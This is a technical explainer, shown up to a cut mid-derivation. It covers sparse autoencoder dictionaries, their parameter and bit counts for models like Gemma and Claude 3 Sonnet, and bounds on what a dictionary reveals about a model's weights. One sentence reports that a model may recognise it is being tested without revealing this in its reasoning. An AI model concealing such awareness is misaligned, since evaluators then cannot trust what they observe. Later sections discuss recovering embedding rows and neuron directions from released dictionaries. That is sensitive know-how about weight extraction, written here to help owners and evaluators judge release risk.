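# How much a sparse autoencoder dictionary reveals about a model's weights

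## Dictionaries, weights and why the comparison is made

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network. It takes a vector from inside that network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a table of thousands or millions called the dictionary. Dictionaries are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how language models work internally. A dictionary can hold more numbers than the layer it describes, or even than the whole model, which raises the question of how much someone could learn from it about the model's weights.

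### Weights, activations and the matrices of a layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers that are learned in training and then stay the same for every text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as the direct effect of each unit on another in every context where they appear. Activations are vectors that the model computes from its weights and a particular text, one for each token at each point in the network.

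Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that each read from and add to a residual stream, a running vector kept for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. At any later point, it is the sum of that embedding and everything the earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

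Each layer adds to the stream twice, once from attention and once from an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that run in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ each turn a token's stream vector into a much shorter one, often of 64 or 128 entries. For each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, then converts the results into positive shares that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ produces another short vector for each token. The head averages these value vectors according to the shares, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to full width so that it can be added to the stream.

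The MLP works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{in}}\,h\big)$$

Here $h$ is the stream vector. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps it to a set of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has entries. The gate matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ produces a second vector of the same length. This vector passes through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ and then multiplies the first vector entry by entry, so it sets how much of each neuron gets through. The output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the stream. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is a neuron output vector, which is what one neuron adds to the stream when it is active. The original transformer had no gate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a model that has one.

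### The sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons, the obvious units to study in an MLP, are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggested that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction, a particular combination of neurons, for each concept, with some overlap between directions. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those directions. The case against neurons has since weakened a little, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

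McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models, write the autoencoder as two equations:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The activation $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one latent. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, with an encoder vector that detects it (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a decoder direction that it writes (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dictionary is the set of all decoder directions. Some releases contain only these directions. A "dictionary with encoder" also includes $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$.

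The function $\sigma$ turns most latents off. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries, and JumpReLU, which McDougall and colleagues use, zeroes any entry below a threshold learned for each latent.

The encoder vector stores the pattern that the latent detects in the activation, and the encoder bias (with the threshold, if there is one) stores how good the match must be before the latent fires. The decoder direction stores what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder vectors can differ. McDougall and colleagues start training with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, then let the two change independently. The decoder bias stores the part of the reconstruction that is the same for every token.

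Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small on average over a great many activations (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using latents, and $\lambda$ sets how large it is. $S$ is either the sum of the latents' strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of latents that are on (an L0 penalty). Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most trainers prevent this by holding decoder directions at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

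Only activations appear in this loss. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training does not use the directions' effects on the model's output. Some training does use these effects. McDougall and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a few of their autoencoders with gradients that pass back through the base model, so that the reconstructions would also preserve its predictions.

Researchers train dictionaries at several points of a layer. McDougall and colleagues cover three in every layer: the outputs of the attention heads just before $W_O$, the output of the MLP after a rescaling step, and the residual stream after the MLP has added to it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the attention output after $W_O$ instead. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations inside the MLP, while Templeton and colleagues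 used the residual stream halfway through their model, partly because the stream is narrower than the MLP and working with it takes less compute. The choice affects which weights a dictionary is naturally compared with. A dictionary of MLP outputs has directions in the same space as the neuron output vectors, so the two can be compared directly, rescaling aside. Just before $W_O$, the activations are mixtures of value vectors, so the natural comparison is with $W_V$.

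A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, while an autoencoder approximates a single set of vectors.

### One token through three latents

Take a model whose residual stream has only two entries, and an autoencoder with three latents. The token is "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", and its activation is $x = (4, 5)$. The decoder bias is $(1, 1)$, and the latents look like this:

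| Latent | Encoder vector | Encoder bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: large structures | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2: San Francisco | (−2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 3: the Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | −2.4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The encoder computes 4 − 5 + 0 = −1 for latent 1, −8 + 5 + 1 = −2 for latent 2, and 2.4 + 4 − 2.4 = 4 for latent 3. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so only latent 3 fires, with strength 4. The decoder then computes (1, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 4.2). This reconstruction misses the true activation by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the L1 penalty for latent 3 is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the loss is 1.4.

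Training would improve on this. If the bias of latent 3 rises to −1.4, its strength becomes 5, the reconstruction is exact and the loss falls to 0.5. Latents 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4 would also rebuild the activation exactly, but with a penalty of 0.7. Three directions in a two-dimensional space always leave more than one way to write the same vector, and the penalty selects among them. It also introduces a small distortion. The best strength for latent 3 on this token is 4.95, because going from there to 5 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect. An L0 penalty avoids it because the penalty is the same however strongly a latent fires.

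Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoder dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The largest contains a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### When data can fix a weight

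Even complete knowledge of a model's behaviour would not determine every weight, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves everything observed unchanged. For example, reordering the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the same way renumbers an MLP's neurons but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Attention has another symmetry, because queries and keys affect the attention pattern only through their dot product. Elhage and colleagues therefore write the pattern in terms of the single product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and any two matrices with that product give the same pattern.

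Whether a change counts as a symmetry depends on what the observer can see. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate every matrix that touches the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. Someone who sees only the model's answers could never detect the rotation, but someone who has the activations could, because the rotation changes them. Dictionaries also have symmetries. The simplest is reordering the columns, whose order *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls arbitrary.

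The data places a separate limit on what can be learned about the weights. The support of a layer's inputs is the set of directions they occupy on the data used. Suppose a matrix has a single row $(a, b)$ and every input has two equal entries, $(t, t)$. The output is always $(a+b)\,t$, so these inputs cannot distinguish $a$ from $b$, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every output unchanged. An input like $(1, 0)$ would distinguish them, but it lies outside the support.

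A quantity is identifiable if no other value of it would have produced the available data. In the example, $a+b$ is identifiable but $a$ is not. Papers on autoencoders often apply the word to the dictionary instead of the model's weights. Barez and colleagues call an autoencoder identifiable if training recovers the true underlying features, up to reordering and rescaling. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires independent training runs on unlimited data to arrive at approximately the same dictionary, up to order and sign. A dictionary could meet either standard and still leave most of the model's weights undetermined.

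### Three meanings of "information about the weights"

A dictionary's size can mean the number of values it stores, which is easy to count and often large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, has 16 latents for every entry of the residual stream, and 64 in the widest case. But this count is a poor guide to how much information a dictionary holds, since two copies of a dictionary store twice as many values as one and no more information. In the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so most of its stored values play hardly any part in describing the model's activations.

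Statistical dependence is a different matter. It measures how far knowledge of the dictionary narrows down the weights. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be any of 1,024 candidates, which amounts to 10 bits of uncertainty. If the dictionary rules out all but four of them, 2 bits remain, and the dictionary carried 8 bits about the weights. The general form of this calculation is the mutual information between weights $W$ and dictionary $D$:

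$$I(W;D) = H(W) - H(W\mid D)$$

$H(W)$ is the uncertainty about the weights beforehand, and $H(W\mid D)$ is the average uncertainty left once the dictionary is known. The difference between them cannot exceed $H(W)$, however large the dictionary is, and it depends on which candidate weights were plausible beforehand. It can also be much smaller than the dictionary's size, because some of the dictionary's contents come from the training text and from the random numbers used to initialize it.

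Recoverability is whether someone could actually compute weights from the dictionary and whatever else they have. Dependence does not guarantee this. For example, a cryptographic hash of a weights file is a short string that depends on every weight. Anyone can use it to check whether a suspected copy is genuine, but there is no practical way to reconstruct the file from it. Dependence does limit how much can be recovered, so a very small value would rule out substantial recovery, while a large one would leave the question open. Recovery may also be partial, yielding only a few neuron output vectors, or only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ on the support.

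### Taking a dictionary out of a closed model

The comparison matters most where the weights are secret. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals, because a model may recognise that it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning. Providers fear for their trade secrets, so *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise in which evaluators work inside sealed hardware that exposes analytical signals but no raw parameters, with a controlled exit for data that "bounds extraction risk". In a related arrangement, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports an evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model under cryptographic guarantees. A researcher working in a sealed facility may well want to train a dictionary and take it away, and the model's owner must then judge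 what the dictionary reveals. Each decoder direction of a residual stream dictionary has as many entries as the stream itself, so the file shows how wide the model is. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Owners have been careful so far. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off certain plots. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the autoencoders they said they would release were for open-source models.

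## Counting parameters and bits

A sparse autoencoder with $M$ latents, trained on activations with $n$ entries, stores two vectors of length $n$ for every latent, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. Its size is therefore roughly

$$\text{parameters} \approx 2Mn$$

A JumpReLU autoencoder also has a bias and a threshold for each latent, plus a decoder bias with $n$ entries, so the exact count is $2Mn + 2M + n$. The extra terms add less than 0.2% in every case below. A release with only the decoder directions has about half as many numbers.

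The model fixes $n$, but whoever trains the dictionary chooses $M$. Given enough money for training, a dictionary can outgrow any model.

### Five worked cases

In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The 9B model's residual stream has 3,584 entries, and its dictionaries range from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents. The formula gives about 0.12 billion parameters for the narrowest and 7.5 billion for the widest. McDougall and colleagues later released dictionaries for Gemma 3 with up to "1m" latents, which is assumed to mean 1,048,576 in the Gemma 3 rows below. The last row is for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

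| Model | Activation width | Latents | Dictionary with encoder (billions) | One layer (billions) | Whole model (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16,384 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 7.5 | 0.20 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 1.3 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 | 11.3 | 0.41 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 1.1 | under 0.25 | 8 |

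The layer sizes follow from the shapes of the matrices. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists a feedforward dimension of 28,672 for the 9B model, which is twice the number of neurons because it counts the gate matrix and the input matrix together. Each layer's MLP therefore has 14,336 neurons and 154 million parameters, and its attention has 44 million parameters. The 42 layers, including their small rescaling vectors, and the final rescaling vector after them add up to exactly the 8,324,201,984 non-embedding parameters in the report.

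*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the shape of every matrix in Gemma 3 27B. The matrices in each layer have 413 million parameters, so the 62 layers have 25.6 billion, which matches the non-embedding count in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a network built from the 270M model's weights, gives that model's width. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives the width of Llama 3.1 8B and its number of layers, 32. The model has 8 billion parameters including embeddings, so each layer has fewer than 0.25 billion.

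The 270M model has the largest dictionaries relative to its own size. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) lists 170 million parameters in the model's embeddings and 100 million in its transformer layers. A single million-latent dictionary has about five times as many parameters as the whole model and 13 times as many as its transformer layers. McDougall and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the residual stream at four depths, with three levels of sparsity at each. These twelve dictionaries contain about 16 billion parameters in total, compared with the model's 0.27 billion.

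### The weights that a dictionary describes

The right comparison for a dictionary depends on where in the network its activations come from, so most of these dictionaries should not be compared with a single layer.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. Earlier layers affect that output only through the inputs they supply, so it is natural to compare a dictionary trained on MLP outputs with a single MLP. Each MLP in Gemma 2 9B has 154 million parameters. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about three-quarters as many parameters, and one with 131,072 latents has six times as many.

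The residual stream accumulates the output of every layer so far, so a residual-stream dictionary should be compared with all of those layers plus the embedding table. Lieberum and colleagues trained million-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, counting from zero. Each has 7.5 billion parameters. The weights that produce the activations total 2.9 billion at layer 9, 5.1 billion at layer 20 and 7.3 billion at layer 31, so the first dictionary is 2.6 times the size of the weights it is compared with, and the last is about the same size. In Gemma 3 27B, a million-latent dictionary at layer 53 has less than half as many parameters as the embedding table and layers that produce its activations.

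So nearly every dictionary in the table is larger than a layer, but that comparison means little for dictionaries on the residual stream. The striking cases are very wide dictionaries for small models and dictionaries near the start of a network.

### Whole suites and two closed models

Researchers usually train many dictionaries on one model. Lieberum and colleagues report that the main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, or over 2,000 autoencoders counting versions with different sparsity. They give the total number of parameters as "hundreds of billions". Counting one dictionary for each combination of model, layer, site and width in their list gives about 220 billion. About 168 billion of these are in dictionaries for the pretrained 9B model, which is about 18 times the number of parameters in the model itself.

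McDougall and colleagues trained over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, an even larger suite, and stored about 110 petabytes of data. The five Gemma 3 models have about 45 billion parameters in total, or 90 billion counting the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions separately. The trillion includes parameters in transcoders and in autoencoders that span several layers, which are not dictionaries in the strict sense.

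The best-known dictionaries of closed models, all from 2024, are one for GPT-4 with 16 million latents and three for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved on to other models. Nobody outside the companies can compute the parameter count of any of the four dictionaries, because neither company has published the width of the activations. For every thousand entries of width, the formula gives 32 billion parameters for the GPT-4 dictionary and 68 billion for the largest Claude dictionary.

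### Bits that carry nothing

Parameter counts are awkward for comparing information because a parameter can be stored in more or fewer bits. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision, at which the million-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 9B fills 30 gigabytes. The model fills 18.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 16 bits, the dictionary would fill 15 gigabytes, less than the model.

Some of those bits are pure convention. Recording one particular order of the latents, out of the $M!$ possible ones, takes

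$$\log_2(M!) \approx M(\log_2 M - 1.44)\ \text{bits}$$

For a million latents this is 19.5 million bits, or fewer than 19 for each latent.

Scaling wastes about as many bits as order does, because one number per latent only sets how its scale is split between encoder and decoder. Lieberum and colleagues hold every decoder direction at length one, but the file still stores a redundant number for each, since the last entry of a direction follows from the others, apart from its sign. At 16 bits per number, this wastes another 17 million bits. Order and scaling together account for 36 million bits out of 120 billion, or 0.03%, which is far too small to change any comparison.

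Idle and repeated latents matter much more. Most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary are idle, and Lieberum and colleagues say that many of their 30 million latents probably overlap.

The encoder can also have fewer parameters. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces KronSAE, an autoencoder that computes two short lists of strengths, $p$ and $q$. It then sets each latent to the square root of the product of one entry of $p$ and one entry of $q$. Two lists of four entries yield 16 latents from eight encoder vectors. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, KronSAE explained about as much variance as a standard TopK autoencoder. Good reconstruction therefore seems possible without many of an ordinary encoder's parameters.

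KronSAE is a new autoencoder trained with a smaller encoder, so the result does not measure how far an existing dictionary can be compressed without loss. KronSAE also leaves the decoder, half of the parameters, at full size. There appears to be no published measurement of how many bits a trained decoder holds.

### How many bits a model parameter holds

Such measurements do exist for language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. The researchers know exactly how many bits the data contains, and they subtract the number needed to encode it with the model's help. The difference is the amount the model has stored. As the dataset grows, this amount rises and then levels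 off at the model's capacity.

The models' capacity to store information about their training data was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored nothing about the data. The models in this comparison had between 80,000 and 7 million parameters, so applying the result to models with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

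Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model of 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all of its weights. They mainly studied LoRA adapters, which are a closer parallel to a released dictionary. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model and often shared as a separate file. Tan and colleagues note that its capacity limits what the file can reveal about its training data. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Adapters on MLP matrices stored about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size on attention matrices. Prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors instead, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

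The number of bits a model stores per parameter also depends on what it has to remember. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in transformers that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. Bits per parameter is therefore not a constant that carries over to a sparse autoencoder, which has a different structure and training objective.

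For Gemma 2 9B, the range from 0.78 to 3.95 bits per parameter gives between 7 and 37 billion bits, compared with 148 billion in a 16-bit weights file. Morris and colleagues prove that what a model memorises cannot exceed the entropy of its weights. The smaller numbers are therefore a lower bound on that entropy and don't limit what a dictionary could reveal. The weights can also contain information about their random starting values and the order of the training examples, neither of which helps to predict the data.

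Quantisation reduces the storage a model needs by rounding its weights to fewer digits. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists the 27B model at 54.0 gigabytes in 16-bit form and 14.1 gigabytes in a 4-bit form, or 4.2 bits per weight. Google briefly fine-tuned the 4-bit version to match the original's predictions. A working copy of the model may therefore need far fewer bits than the original file contains, though those bits would not reproduce the original weights.

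### The ceiling on shared information

A dictionary can have far more numbers than its model because training adds no new source of information about the model, however many numbers it writes. Let $X$ be the training text, $R$ the recipe and $s$ the seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator. Training is then a fixed computation $T$:

$$D = T(W, X, R, s)$$

Anyone with all four ingredients can rerun it and get the same dictionary, so the dictionary gives them no new information.

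The activations used to train a dictionary contain far less information than their size suggests, because they can be regenerated from the model and the training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-latent dictionaries on 16 billion tokens. At 3,584 numbers per token and four bytes per number, the activations for one of the dictionaries on the 9B model take up 229 terabytes. The model and the text together take up at most about 55 gigabytes. The model accounts for 18.5 gigabytes and the text for at most 36, since it takes under 18 bits to specify one token from a vocabulary of 256,128.

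In practice, an exact rerun needs a very complete record of the training setup. Lieberum and colleagues ran several training jobs from a shared stream of data, and jobs that ran at different speeds did not all see the same data in the same order. The format of the stored activations also matters. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) tests compressed formats by retraining an autoencoder on the compressed activations and checking how many of its latents reappear. The baseline is how many reappear when only the seed changes, which is itself far from all of them. In every comparison of whole autoencoders, fewer latents reappeared with plain 4-bit storage than with a changed seed. Among the 774 latents with the highest peak activation, the two rates were about equal, at 43.8% and 42.1%.

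The limit on shared information does not depend on whether anyone manages the rerun. The mutual information $I(W;D)$ cannot exceed $H(W)$, and because it also equals $H(D) - H(D\mid W)$, it cannot exceed $H(D)$ either:

$$I(W;D) \le \min\big(H(W),\,H(D)\big)$$

If a toy model's weights fill one byte, there are only 256 possible models, and even a million-byte dictionary can do no more than single out one of them. If the weights fill a million bytes and the dictionary fills one, the dictionary can sort the possible models into at most 256 groups.

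The twelve wide dictionaries for Gemma 3 270M contain 16 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 258 billion bits, while the model's weights take up 4.3 billion. The dictionaries can't hold more information about the weights than the weights contain, so less than 2% of the dictionaries' contents can be information about the weights. The rest must be repetition or come from the text and random seed used to train the dictionaries.

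The narrow dictionary on Gemma 2 9B can't reveal more bits about the weights than it contains. At 32 bits per number, it holds 3.8 billion bits, which is 2.5% of the 148 billion in the weights file. If the weights' real entropy were only 3.6 bits each, the same dictionary could account for up to 11% of the total entropy. This bound doesn't constrain the million-latent dictionary on the same model, because its 241 billion bits are more than the weights file contains.

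Publishing the recipe, including the training text and seed, affects the bound and may be unwelcome to a model's owner, because it can increase the information the dictionary shares with the weights. While the text and seed are secret, they account for some of the dictionary's apparent unpredictability. Once they are public, the weights are the only unknown, so every bit of the dictionary that an outsider could not have predicted is information about the weights. Publication never reduces the shared information if the trainer chose the text and seed independently of the weights. It would also let someone with a suspected copy of the weights rerun the training and compare the results.

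### Capacity and content

A count is most useful to an owner deciding on a release when the dictionary is small, because it can then guarantee that most of the model stays undetermined, whatever method an attacker uses. But a small share of a large model may still be valuable. The narrow dictionary has 3.8 billion bits, more than the 2.5 billion in one complete MLP of Gemma 2 9B at 16 bits per weight. Rounding the dictionary's values to 16 bits before release would reduce it to 1.9 billion bits, too few to hold the whole MLP.

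A file can contain much less information than it has room for, as experiments by Tan and colleagues show. They trained adapters with the same number of parameters in two ways, on a task whose training records included planted secrets. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from the correct answers, stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model learns only from rewards for its own attempts, stored none, because those attempts almost never contained the secrets. What each adapter stored depended on what the training objective exposed it to. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations is not directly trained to copy a weight matrix, though it may learn parts of one if they are good directions for reconstruction.

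A dictionary can contain more numbers than a layer has weights without determining those weights. Even with 7.5 billion numbers for a layer's 0.2 billion weights, many of the numbers may depend on the same few combinations of weights, so each number can't be counted as a separate equation. The number of observations needed to determine a network also depends on the kind of observations.

The size of a dictionary is little evidence of how much it reveals about a model's weights. For example, an MLP-output dictionary on Gemma 2 9B with 16,384 latents has 16,384 decoder directions of 3,584 numbers each. The MLP has 14,336 neuron output vectors of the same length, so the dictionary is large enough to contain all of them, with 2,048 directions left over. But a table of 16,384 random directions would be exactly the same size.

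## What a dictionary alone can determine

An ordinary dictionary depends on a model's weights only through the activations that it learns to rebuild. If two models produce the same activations on the training text, the same recipe and seed will give exactly the same dictionary, however different the models are elsewhere. Let $W_{\le\ell}$ be the weights that help to compute the activations at layer $\ell$, and $W_{>\ell}$ all the others. With $A$ for the activations, and the text $X$, recipe $R$ and seed $s$ as before, the formula for training becomes

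$$D = T\big(A(W_{\le\ell},\,X),\;R,\;s\big)$$

This formula explains most of the limits on what a dictionary can determine. It also suggests two places where decoder directions could be weights, the embedding and an MLP with few active neurons.

### Changes to the weights that leave no trace

The largest gap is the later layers. Replacing every weight in $W_{>\ell}$ with a random number would ruin the model and leave the dictionary unchanged. In terms of mutual information,

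$$I(W_{>\ell};\,D \mid W_{\le\ell}) = 0$$

so the dictionary adds nothing about the later weights for someone who already knows the earlier ones. The condition is there because the model learned all its layers together, and the early layers might hold some clues about the late ones. A dictionary at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B leaves out about 6.3 billion of the model's 9.2 billion weights in this way. One at layer 20 leaves out 4.2 billion.

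The boundary can also fall inside a layer. Activations taken just before a layer's $W_O$ do not depend on that $W_O$ or on the layer's MLP. McDougall and colleagues train their dictionaries on MLP outputs taken after RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root mean square, so doubling $W_{\text{out}}$ would have almost no effect on those dictionaries.

Weights that the data never uses also have no effect on the dictionary. If a token never appears in the training text, its row of the embedding table could contain any numbers, and so could the output vector of a neuron that never fires. More generally, adding a matrix $\Delta$ to $W_{\text{in}}$ changes nothing if $\Delta h = 0$ for every input $h$ in the data, meaning $\Delta$ acts only outside the support. Suppose the stream has 1,000 entries, an MLP's inputs occupy 900 dimensions of it, and the MLP has 4,000 neurons. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$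 can then vary freely in 100 dimensions, which leaves 400,000 free numbers in $W_{\text{in}}$ and another 400,000 in $W_{\text{gate}}$. In real models, the boundary is rarely this sharp. Inputs may vary slightly in the remaining 100 dimensions, so the weights there have some effect on the activations, but an autoencoder that tolerates reconstruction error is unlikely to capture it.

A dictionary alone cannot determine the order of the neurons or the scale of their weights. Renumbering the neurons leaves the MLP's output unchanged. In a gated MLP, so does multiplying a neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by $c$. Setting $c = -1$ reverses the direction of that column, so a dictionary can determine at most the line along which a neuron writes.

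A dictionary of an MLP's outputs also doesn't determine which input produces which output. Suppose one MLP produces $y_1$ for "cat" and $y_2$ for "dog", and another produces them the other way round. If the two words are equally common, both MLPs have the same distribution of outputs, so any dictionary of those outputs has the same loss on both. The dictionary therefore constrains $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ only through the distribution of outputs they lead to. Residual stream dictionaries have a similar limitation, because the stream is a running total that doesn't separate the contributions of different layers.

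### Dictionaries trained through the later layers

Some training methods also use the model's later layers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a frozen model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. They penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting predictions were from the original ones. The gradients that update the dictionary pass back through every later layer, so the formula at the start of this section does not hold for this method.

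It is easiest to follow how weights get in at the end of the network. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying the stream by an output table $U$, which has one row per token. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the reconstruction is

$$\nabla_{\hat{x}} = U^\top g$$

where $g$ contains one number per token, the rate at which the penalty changes with that token's score. This is a weighted sum of the rows of $U$. In plain gradient descent, each step therefore adds a mixture of rows of the output table to the decoder direction of every latent that fired. At earlier layers, the gradient is a mixture that has passed through many more weight matrices.

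End-to-end training changes what a dictionary contains. Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that damaged the model's predictions about equally. The ordinary dictionary needed 69 latents per token, while the end-to-end one needed only 28. But end-to-end dictionaries trained from different seeds had quite different directions, so the seed accounts for much of what they contain. An attacker trying to infer the weights of later layers would have to separate their influence from the seed's. When they also penalised errors in the activations of later layers, the directions became stable across seeds and much closer to those of an ordinary dictionary.

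A dictionary's exposure to the later layers during training can also be brief. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders normally and added the KL penalty only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss that the reconstructions caused. A rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder, which can change its matrices in only two independent directions, gave more than half of the benefit. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 entries, such adapters on the encoder and decoder would have about 270,000 numbers, compared with 302 million in the dictionary. Full fine-tuning changes far more numbers, but the useful part of the correction seems to be small. McDougall and colleagues used a version of this method for the few dictionaries they fine-tuned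 end to end.

The training text can also carry information about later layers' weights into the dictionary. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their dictionaries on responses that the models had written. Every layer affects the words of a response, so here the text $X$ depends on all the weights. This leak is probably small. Given the earlier weights, the dictionary cannot hold more information about the later ones than the responses do, and a company with a public chatbot already releases responses constantly.

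### The embedding table

In a model without learned position vectors, each activation at the embedding output is the current token's row of the embedding table. A dictionary with one latent per token can reconstruct every row exactly, with only one latent active at a time. This solution minimizes the loss of an autoencoder with an L0 penalty and enough latents, unless the penalty is so large that leaving some tokens unexplained gives a lower loss. Each decoder direction is then a row of the table minus the decoder bias, scaled to length one.

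The lengths of the rows may be recoverable too, if the release includes the encoder. Take a latent with encoder vector $w$, encoder bias $b$ and decoder direction $u$, and suppose that the decoder bias is zero. If the latent alone rebuilds the row $s\,u$ exactly, its strength on that row must be $s$:

$$s = s\,(w\cdot u) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{b}{1 - w\cdot u}$$

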